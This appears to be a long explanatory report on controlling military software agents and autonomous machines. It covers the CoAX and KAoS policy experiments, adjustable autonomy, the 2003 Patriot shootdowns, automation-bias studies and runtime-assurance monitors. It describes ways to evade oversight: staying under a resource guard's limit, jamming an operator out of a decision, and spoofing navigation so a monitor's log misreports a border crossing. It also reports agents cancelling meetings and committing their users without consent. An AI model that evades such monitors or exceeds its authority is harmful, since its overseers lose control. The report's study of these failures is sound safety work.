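Arabello comes from the Coalition Agents eXperiment (CoAX), which ran from February 2000 to October 2002 as part of DARPA's CoABS programme. It had 26 formal partners from Britain, the United States and Australia, according to Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues in *The coalition agents experiment*. The partners wanted to show that agents could help connect incompatible national systems into one command system, and that policies could control both the agents and the information they shared.

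The scenario is set in 2012, after a warming climate has turned part of the Sudanese plain into valuable farmland. Gao has seized land from its neighbour Agadez and set up a puppet state, Binni, there. A UN force arrives, and Gao joins it as the host nation, then feeds it the false reports described in the previous section.

For its first large demonstration, in 2000, CoAX aimed to manage about 25 agents in six domains. The domains represented headquarters, nations and shared tasks such as observation. Agents carried data between a British program for planning air attacks and an American one for scheduling transport flights. *Coalition Agents Experiment* (Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues, 2002) reports that the two programs had never worked together before.

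The coalition distrusted Gao, so the organisers ran Gao's observer agent inside the Aroma virtual machine. During the demonstration the agent turned hostile and used so much computing capacity that other agents slowed down. A guard measured the agent's consumption and, when it exceeded a set limit, triggered a policy change that made Aroma cut the agent's resources. Nobody had to identify the agent as hostile for this to happen. An operator could then reduce its resources further by hand.

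Gao's false reports were a different problem, because a false report need not use more computing capacity than a true one. Once the coalition realised what Gao was doing, an administrator could block the planning program from contacting Gao's agents, and CoAX published a picture of such a policy. The policy could stop the reports, but people or other software had to work out that they were false.

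In the 2001 demonstration, enemy fighters threatened a surveillance aircraft whose computers were running some of the coalition's agents. Administrators used Nomads to copy the running agents to a ground station, where they continued from the same point.

The final demonstration took place in Newport, Rhode Island, in October 2002. *Dynamic Agent Systems in the CoAX Binni 2002 Experiment* (Wark, Zschorn and colleagues, 2003) describes more than 60 agents from some 20 organisations, running on 12 laptops connected by an isolated network. In the scenario, submarines from Agadez damage an Australian ship, and Arabello offers its sensors to fill the gap in the coalition's coverage. Once the ship's sensor is working again, the coalition shares the sensor's images with Arabello. Australia does not want to reveal how good the sensor is, so a policy lowers the resolution of the images before they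 are sent. A policy can therefore change an action as well as allow or stop it.

More than a hundred senior officials and officers attended the demonstration. The organisers had evidently concluded beforehand that agents significantly aid a coalition command system, because CoAX's handout for the attendees described the events in the future tense but also said the organisers felt that the demonstration "has shown" this.

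In a scripted demonstration, CoAX showed that software from many organisations could exchange data under common rules, that administrators could change those rules during operation, and that a virtual machine could restrain an agent that used too much capacity. These were real achievements in 2000. Because the organisers knew what the attacker would do, the demonstration could not show how often the guard would miss an attack or restrain a legitimate agent during a busy period. An attacker free to improvise might have stayed just below the limit or spread the load over many agents.

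CoAX also did not measure the benefit to commanders. Allsopp and colleagues report that the agents got help to a critically injured sailor 30 minutes earlier, but both the sailor and the helicopter were simulated. To support the claim that agents significantly improve a command system, the organisers would have needed a second group of staff handling the same events without agents. Wark and colleagues openly state that one of the 60 agents, which was supposed to brief the ship's crew as an animated character, only played a film made in advance. This has little bearing on the policies, but it shows how far a demonstration can differ from a working system.

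### More agents, and robots

The KAoS developers also took part in Ultralog, a logistics project with more than a thousand agents, where they worked with the security company Network Associates to keep the system running under attack. Administrators cannot write rules for each agent at that scale, so they write rules for whole domains and classes. This also reduces the number of comparisons, because KAoS may have to check every policy against every other. Ten policies make 45 pairs, but a thousand make almost half a million. One rule for a domain of a thousand agents therefore takes far less computation to check than a thousand separate rules.

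In 2006, Johnson and colleagues applied KAoS to robots in a project for the US Navy. One person supervised four wheeled robots searching for a clear lane for an amphibious landing. After the robots found one, the operator closed off an area where landing craft would assemble. The robots drove around that area on their way back, without anyone having reprogrammed them. Checking an action against the rules took about ten milliseconds, and actions not covered by any rule went through without noticeable delay.

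Ten milliseconds is short enough for a decision about where to drive but can be too long for keeping a machine balanced. The developers accept that their policies do not suit such low-level control and present them as an addition to ordinary control engineering. They mention a drone that followed an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots because it had no information about the taxiing speed limit its operators knew. A policy would have been well suited to catching this mistake, since speed is easy to measure and the command passes through software that can stop it.

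Forbidding a robot to do one thing can have unexpected effects on other tasks. In a project for NASA, an astronaut asked a robot for a photograph while a policy forbade the robot to move. The policy did not mention photography, but the robot was out of range and would have had to drive closer, so the task failed. The robot was then obliged to tell the astronaut about the failure and to try to hand the task to another robot, with the astronaut's approval. The second robot beeped, moved and took the picture.

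In a project on transport security, the team also let software suspend a rule. A component called Kaa watched for emergencies, and when it detected a fire inside a closed area, it let in robots that could help. Without this exception, the rule would have kept fire-fighting robots out. But the exception also makes the area's security depend on the fire detector, and an enemy could light a fire to get the robots inside. The article reports no measurements of the benefits of policy control, which the team planned to measure next.

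### Rules that depend on what has happened

Military permissions often last for only part of an operation. An early version of KAoS handled this poorly, and Uszok and colleagues listed conditions and time among its weaknesses in 2003. *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) reports that the group kept developing the system over the next five years.

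In *Analysis and Run-Time Verification of Dynamic Security Policies*, the British group of Janicke, Siewe and colleagues (2006) presented access rules designed to change at a given time or after an event, and illustrated them with a simple set of agents simulating a platoon. They wrote the rules in interval temporal logic, which describes a stretch of time as a sequence of states. A formula can specify one rule for the first part of the sequence and another for the rest.

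Suppose a medical agent may read soldiers' heart rates only between a report of a casualty and the casualty's evacuation. A fixed rule would have to allow these readings always or never. With a time-dependent rule, a checking program can track the platoon's state as it changes. If the casualty report arrives at 14:05 and the evacuation ends at 14:40, a reading at 14:20 is acceptable and one at 14:50 breaks the rule. The program can prevent a breach if it checks before the agent receives the data, but otherwise it can only detect the breach.

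Rules of this kind take more care to write, because the writer has to consider the order of events as well as the events themselves. If the evacuation report never arrives, the medical agent keeps its access indefinitely unless someone has set a time limit. Janicke later used a small case study in *The Role of Dynamic Security Policy in Military Scenarios* to test whether armed forces need flexible security policies to reorganise quickly. A small case can show that such policies are useful, but it can hardly show that forces need them.

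### What outside rules cannot reach

A policy can control an action only if the ontology has a term for it and an enforcer can intercept it. KAoS menus offer administrators only actions for which an enforcer exists. This prevents administrators from issuing a rule that nothing would enforce, but they may be unable to write some rules they need.

Software can easily intercept an agent's attempt to send a message or cross a line on a map, but no single command identifies misleading an ally or using excessive force, since the same command may be right in one situation and wrong in another. Enforcers also have no access to an agent's reasoning. A BDI agent may adopt a harmful plan without breaking any rule, and KAoS can respond only when the plan leads to a forbidden step. Permission limits for today's language-model agents have the same weakness.

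People can also make mistakes when they turn a rule into code. Donnelly, Madden and colleagues, in *Dynamic policy enforcement in JBI information management services*, observe that engineers often introduce errors when they translate plain-English policies into many low-level settings. They used KAoS to replace those settings with fewer, more general rules, which should reduce errors but does not rule them out. Bradshaw and colleagues' article prints the code for a version of P1 and explains that it forbids Arabello's agents to send unencrypted messages to outsiders, but the code forbids all messages to outsiders, encrypted or not. This mistake makes the rule stricter, so it would probably have come to light when legitimate messages failed to arrive, whereas a mistake that made the rule too lenient would produce no complaints.

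Even a correctly written rule works only if the groups it names have the right members. P4 lets Arabello's reports go to members of the coalition's domain. If Gao's agents were still registered there, P4 would let them receive the reports too. Arabello does not control that membership, and its policies do not stop a coalition agent from forwarding the reports it receives.

The hardest problem is that permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. Arabello's intelligence agent may send any report on an enemy submarine. One report reveals little about Arabello's sensors, but a coalition partner with several hundred reports could estimate where the sensors are by comparing the places where Arabello detects submarines with the places where it never does. Arabello would then have revealed a secret without breaking P1 or P4. Uszok and colleagues acknowledged that KAoS did not yet reason adequately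 about actions composed of smaller ones.

Limits on totals can help, as Aroma's limit on computing capacity did against Gao's agent. A rule that takes account of past events could stop the intelligence agent after its fiftieth report. But someone has to decide in advance which total to limit and what number is safe. Fifty reports may already be enough to reveal the sensors, and the limit may also block a later warning that would have saved a ship. If several agents each send a few reports from different computers, each guard will count only its own small share unless the designers have made the guards pool their counts.

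## How is authority divided between people and agents, and does human supervision work?

Software that enforces policies cannot determine from a command alone whether an agent is about to use excessive force or mislead an ally. Armed forces usually leave such judgements to a person, who must be reachable, well informed and alert. In adjustable autonomy, the authority to decide moves between a person and an agent during operation, so that the person makes the decisions that need human judgement and the agent makes the rest.

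### Scales of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles at MIT, described ten levels of automation. In the version that engineers usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time. From level 7 up it acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

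British researchers made a shorter scale for fighter pilots, Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT).

| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, commanded | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, at call | Advises when asked | Decides and acts |
| 2, advisory | Advises without being asked | Decides and acts |
| 3, in support | Acts once the pilot approves | Approves or refuses |
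| 4, direct support | Acts unless the pilot objects | Can revoke the action |
| 5, automatic | Acts | Can interrupt |

The important boundary is between level 3, which has a human in the loop, and level 4, which has a human on the loop. If the pilot is distracted and says nothing, a level 3 system does not act, while a level 4 system goes ahead.

PACT sets a level of autonomy for each task, because one fixed level for a whole aircraft proved too crude. The right level also changes during a flight, since a pilot who is willing to approve each turn on a quiet patrol has no time to do so in a dogfight.

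Setting a separate level of autonomy for each task still does not distinguish what an agent is able to do from what policy allows or requires it to do. Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) drew this distinction in *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*. A drone may be able to land on a road but have no permission to, or have permission to identify vehicles but lack a good enough camera. Moving it up a level does not show whether its abilities or its permissions have changed. The group, which also developed KAoS, doubted that "more" and "less" autonomy fit on a single scale. They advised keeping an agent's permissions within what it can probably achieve, and balancing convenience (handing over all the work) with comfort (keeping back whatever the agent cannot be trusted to do well).

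### When should an agent ask?

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) used a calculation to decide when authority should move between people and agents, after a simpler method had made embarrassing mistakes in their own office. Their research group at the University of Southern California used a system called Electric Elves, which gave each member a software agent named Friday. The system used handheld computers of around 2000 to help it reschedule meetings, order lunch and find seminar speakers.

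The original Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time ran out and it had to make a decision. Tambe's Friday generalised too far from a few examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director. It also volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. Another Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly following a rule it had learned, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

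A fixed limit doesn't adjust for how much harm a mistake would do or how long people take to answer. Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks, about an hour by handheld computer, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk.

Scerri and colleagues therefore had the agent compare strategies by their expected value. Suppose the agent asks a person and takes the decision back if no answer has come by time T. The expected value of this strategy is

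EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q<sub>H</sub>(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] × [Q<sub>A</sub>(T) − W(T)].

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t. Q<sub>H</sub> and Q<sub>A</sub> are the expected quality of the human's decision and the agent's, which combine the chance of a mistake with the damage it would do. W(t) is the loss from leaving the matter undecided until t. The part before the plus sign covers cases where the person answers in time, and the rest covers cases where the agent has to act. The agent acts at once if T is zero and always waits if T is infinite.

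In an invented example, a surveillance drone sees a convoy leave a bridge and has to choose between following it and photographing the next bridge. The operator's choice is worth 100 points on average and the drone's own choice 60. In each minute, an operator who has not yet answered has a 50% chance of answering, and for simplicity the answer arrives at the end of the minute. The total loss from waiting is 5 points after one minute, 15 after two and 45 after three. From the fourth minute onwards, the convoy is out of sight and the total loss stays at 135.

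| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 60 |
| Ask, act after one minute | 75 |
| Ask, act after two minutes | 80 |
| Ask, act after three minutes | 77.5 |
| Always wait for an answer | 71.25 |

With a two-minute deadline, there is a 50% chance of a good decision after one minute (100 − 5), a 25% chance of one after two minutes (100 − 15), and a 25% chance that the drone has to choose for itself (60 − 15). The expected value is 47.5 + 21.25 + 11.25 = 80. Waiting a third minute would give a 50% chance of gaining 40 points, an expected gain of 20, but the added delay would subtract 30 points.

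Small changes in the numbers change what the drone should do. If the operator is busy and has only a one-in-ten chance of answering in any minute, each minute of waiting gains at most 4 points and loses at least 5, so the drone should act at once. Now suppose the decision is whether to fire, and the drone's own choice is worth −200 points because its mistakes kill civilians. Each minute of waiting then gains 150 points, which is always more than it loses, so the drone should never take the decision back from the operator.

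The deadline helps only because the penalty for waiting grows faster over time. If waiting lost a steady 15 points a minute, the drone would face the same choice every minute, with 20 points to gain and 15 to lose, and should keep waiting. Scerri and colleagues proved more generally that if the chance of a reply stays constant and the penalty does not accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should leave the decision with the person indefinitely.

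An agent can also give its user more time to answer. Friday, for example, could delay a meeting by 15 minutes, though this annoyed the other participants. In the researchers' model, such a delay helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply, because a user who nearly always answers quickly does not need the extra time and one who hardly ever answers will not use it.

Friday used the new method around the clock for several months and made many thousands of these decisions, which the team reported were consistently sensible. But some users did not want to rely on a calculation for everything, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions whatever the expected value. A military designer would need such limits even more, because the calculation depends on Q<sub>A</sub>, the agent's estimate of how well it will decide. If that estimate is too high, the agent will consult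 its operator too rarely, and probably in the situations it understands least. An enemy who knows the deadline could also exclude the operator from the decision by jamming the radio for two minutes.

### One operator, several aircraft

Adjustable autonomy is meant to let one person in the armed forces direct several machines that each used to need a crew. *Autonomy at Qinetiq*, in The Engineer, describes a first flight demonstration by the British defence company QinetiQ, in which a BAC 1-11 airliner stood in for an uncrewed aircraft. Agent software organised the airliner and several simulated aircraft into a group, while an operator gave the group strategic direction in a simulated attack on a moving ground target.

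The Engineer's *Flight plan* describes a later trial that put the pilot of a modified Tornado fighter in charge of four aircraft. One was a real airliner, and hardware in the back of it simulated the other three. All four appeared separately on the pilot's screens, and the pilot did not know which was real. The software handled much of the work, but only the pilot could decide to fire the simulated weapons. The trial is good evidence that one pilot can direct such a group. QinetiQ also designed the system to greatly reduce the pilot's workload, but to show that it did, the company would have had to compare the trial with the same task flown without the agents.

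Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) obtained better measurements from a simulation, reported in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops sharply once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

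As a rough estimate, if each drone needs one minute of attention in every five, five drones would take up all of an operator's time, and the 70 per cent limit allows three. If better software halves the attention each drone needs, the operator can supervise seven. But these figures are averages, and drones in one area tend to have problems at the same time. When a storm or an attack reaches all seven, the operator receives all their requests in the same minute.

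Too little work causes a different problem, which the US Army discovered in Iraq.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members.

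*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traced the trouble to the system's design. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot works in crowded lower airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. The mode is also mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence what the computer does. The Army at first told crews not to use it. In 1991, Patriot fired automatically at Iraqi Scud missiles because such engagements are too fast and complex for people to conduct. The Army came to trust the mode as a result, which Hawley considered unwarranted.

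The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003 when a Patriot battery's radar displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which listed a whole series of contributory factors:

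- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad, and the Tornado's descent met them.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
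- Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the identification modes that coalition aircraft were using.
- The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about.

If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had followed their rules of engagement, and US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

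The loss of the F/A-18 is in some ways more instructive, because it followed an attempt to strengthen human control. According to Hawley, commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that a person could check again before anything fired. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, this was in effect an order to fire. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker found the F/A-18.

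An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and relied on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had taught them to do. The Defense Science Board also considered causes beyond individual conduct. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft.

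Heavy missile attacks never came. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, according to SpaceNews, and Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles. If a classifier mistook one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would raise about eight false alarms over 41,000 flights. Nearly half of its alarms would then be false, even though its operator had learned that the system is right 99.98 per cent of the time.

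The Army's Patriot commander asked Hawley's laboratory, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" The general described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom and then a minute of panic. Hawley answered that people cannot stay alert for long while nothing happens, and that operators who have been watching rather than acting are slow to notice a fault and take over. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

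### What experiments find

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine automation bias. It includes missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm and following the machine's advice when it is wrong. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected the ship computer's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

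In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger, had been to university, and had taken part in a nine-country survey in 2022. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, and did this for ten aircraft. In most rounds, the participant then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the experimenters described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

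The cadets changed their answers much less often than the public, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the paper gives the rates as 14 and 23 per cent in its summary tables and as 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text. The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to either group. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice for themselves, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of the cases examined.

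Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and suggest that military education may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. The paper's tables show that in the practice rounds, before anyone received advice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is barely better than chance. People who recognise the aircraft have less reason to change their minds and can more easily spot bad advice. The difference may therefore reflect skill at the task more than a better attitude to AI. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets took part for a small course credit, with no lives at stake.

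A larger experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), instead reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, and that more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

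The Australian Army Research Centre published a similarly surprising result from simulations in which participants had to decide whether to use lethal force. Researchers usually assume that people give some weight to an AI's information, but these participants may not always have done so.

These results conflict less with the Patriot inquiries than they appear to, because the conditions differed. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them, had a minute to act and had learned to trust a system that was usually right. A soldier considering a strike in an experiment faces no such threat and can refuse without personal consequences. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one of varying accuracy. The best current interpretation is that people distrust a machine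 when they can see the harm it might do and have time to think, and defer to it when it has a long record of success and delay looks dangerous. The conditions that encourage deference are common in air defence and cyber defence.

### Meaningful human control

If a person at a console can approve a strike without really controlling it, control must require more than approval. Diplomats and campaigners call what is missing "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out a philosophical theory of it with two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

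Tracking requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. For example, the system would have to detect whether children were near the target and behave differently if they were. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but mostly by checking for snow, because the wolves in its training pictures usually stood in snow. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A weapon could similarly pass its tests and then fail in a landscape that the testers had not used.

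Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that the commanders who use it are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. No single person then meets both requirements, so nobody can fairly be blamed. This can happen without anyone making an unusual mistake.

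The Patriot of 2003 fits this description closely. Its computer responded to a flight path and a missing radio reply. A friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder can share both with a missile, so the computer did not track the distinction its commanders cared about. As for tracing, Hawley had described the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper, which an investigator later said had predicted everything that happened. But Hawley was an adviser, and the commanders with authority trusted the system.

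Under the theory, a person's approval of each attack is not enough for control, because someone who merely presses a button when a light comes on satisfies neither condition. Such approval is also not always necessary. A commander who thoroughly understands a weapon and uses it only where it behaves as intended could in principle control it without approving each shot, although Peter Asaro and other critics insist on a human decision close to the moment of every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can meet the tracing condition at present, because they would have to know so much about a weapon's accuracy, software and vulnerability to tampering.

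Control in this sense does not make an attack right. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon against a town may meet both conditions and still commit a war crime. The theory also leaves designers with hard questions, such as whose reasons a system should track and how reliably. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to make the theory easier to apply by resolving an ambiguity in it.

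### Can training and better design repair supervision?

Many specialists accept that human supervision often fails but think that armed forces can correct most of the failures. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* rejects the belief that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology. On this view, clearer displays, better training and fewer decisions for each operator would do much to improve supervision.

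The case for better design is strong where a fault is specific. A warning that ready launchers would fire at once might have saved the F/A-18, and narrower criteria or the missing codes might have saved the Tornado. General improvements are harder to specify. Slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare course (2004) describe Patriot's display as showing friendly aircraft in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red. These colours are quick to read, but they show the computer's conclusion without its reasons, so an operator who sees only red has nothing to check it against. More explanation would help if it included evidence the operator could test. The Israeli experiment shows that detail makes people more willing to accept a machine's recommendation, which helps only if the recommendation is correct.

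Training has a more mixed record. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, and it added a layer of oversight to decisions to fire. But Hawley reports that the Army did not lengthen training substantially and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. In later tests, crews repeated the same kinds of mistake when events departed from the script. An army could fix some of this by changing its spending and personnel policy. A deeper problem is that operators are needed most in extreme situations, which are the hardest to rehearse.

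Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when they can trust a system. This works best if the system's strengths and weaknesses follow a pattern they can learn. Today's AI models are less predictable. Cody Nichols (2026) points out in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. An operator who had watched it succeed at the robotics task would have had no reason to check its work on the ten-second one.

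Reducing the number of decisions is probably the most effective of the three repairs, because it gives people time to check whether the machine is right. But armed forces have the least reason to adopt it, since they buy these systems largely for speed and volume. Shereshevsky gives an example in which human analysts find a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds fifty in a day. If a proper review takes two hours, one reviewer could check the year's hundred targets in about five weeks. Fifty a day would require 13 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. A single reviewer would have less than ten minutes for each target.

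In some fights, the enemy determines how many decisions operators face, and nobody can reduce that number. Despite the criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot, and that a highly automated mode is right in that case. The operators' most important decision then comes before the first launch, when they choose whether to switch that mode on and which parts of the sky it may fire into.

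## What keeps an agent within bounds when no one can intervene?

An operator who has switched on an automatic air-defence mode may have no useful decision left to make. Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* describes the Phalanx, a naval gun that in automatic mode searches for missiles, tracks them and fires at them without an operator. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, which leaves nobody time to check what the radar has found. Jamming prevents supervision of slower machines, since a drone that has lost its radio link may fly for an hour without contact. Operators also can't closely supervise large numbers of drones, since looking at each of 130 drones for five seconds would take one person almost 11 minutes.

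When no one can intervene, an agent's limits have to be enforced on board. Policy enforcers like those of KAoS can do this, but a fast-moving machine also needs a check on where a command will take it.

### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller when the machine is about to leave a safe region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) is a tutorial on the technique. The complex controller is whatever normally flies the machine, such as a person, a BDI agent or a neural network that nobody can fully verify. Its commands pass through the monitor before they reach the engine and control surfaces. A backup controller is always ready with a simple manoeuvre, such as braking or turning away.

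The safe region contains only those states from which the backup manoeuvre still works, so it is smaller than the region where nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. A vehicle approaching an obstacle at speed v, with distance d left and maximum braking a, is in the safe region if v² ≤ 2ad. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop.

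Many times a second, the monitor takes the complex controller's latest command, predicts the state one step later and checks whether that state is safe. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as

u<sub>act</sub> = u<sub>des</sub> if φ(u<sub>des</sub>) is in C<sub>S</sub>, and u<sub>act</sub> = u<sub>b</sub> otherwise.

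Here u<sub>des</sub> is the complex controller's command, φ(u<sub>des</sub>) the state it would lead to, C<sub>S</sub> the safe region, u<sub>b</sub> the backup's command and u<sub>act</sub> the command that reaches the machine. If the complex controller's command passes the check, the backup will still work at the next step. If the command fails, the machine is still inside the safe region, so the backup can take over now. Repeating this argument at each step proves that the machine never leaves the region, whatever the complex controller does. Engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety proof each time someone retrains the neural network.

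Designers can calculate the whole safe region beforehand, but this takes too much computation for complicated machines. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends somewhere the machine can stay. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup manoeuvre usually ends with it circling, which is safe only while the fuel lasts.

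### A drone approaching a border

Suppose a surveillance drone must not cross a straight border. It flies at 50 m/s and can turn with a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², which takes a bank of about 45 degrees. The radius of the turn is v²/a = 50²/10 = 250 metres. A drone heading straight for the border keeps getting closer until it has turned through 90 degrees, so it needs all 250 metres. If the system takes half a second to respond, the drone covers another 25 metres first. The monitor must therefore act by the time the border is 275 metres away. At 100 m/s the distance would be 1,050 metres, because doubling the speed quadruples the radius and doubles the distance covered during the delay.

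The proof is only as reliable as the model it is based on. A 10 m/s wind towards the border would carry the drone nearly 90 metres further during the delay and the turn, so a monitor whose model left out wind would let the drone cross.

An enemy can do worse by transmitting false satellite-navigation signals, a technique called spoofing. Suppose the signals make the drone appear 300 metres further from the border than it is. When the monitor reads 275 metres, the drone is already 25 metres past the border, and the delay and the turn take it to 300 metres past. The monitor has worked as designed, and its log will record that the drone turned back at the border.

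Hobbs and colleagues mention "reasonableness checks", which test whether incoming data are within a plausible range. A check on sudden jumps would catch a 300-metre shift in one second, but it could easily miss the same shift spread evenly over five minutes. Designers can also assume that the position may be wrong by up to 300 metres and have the monitor act at 575 metres. That protects the border only if the error the enemy introduces stays below 300 metres. Position sources that do not depend on outside radio signals are more robust. Hellström describes how the Tomahawk cruise missile uses inertial navigation, compares the height of the ground below with stored maps, and matches camera images near the target.

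### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best operational evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

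Doby (2014) explains in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* that Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fielding in autumn 2014, compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery immediately. When that path, plus a safety margin, meets the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear.

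Preventing collisions was the third priority in the design, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery, because an alert pilot would have pulled up by then.

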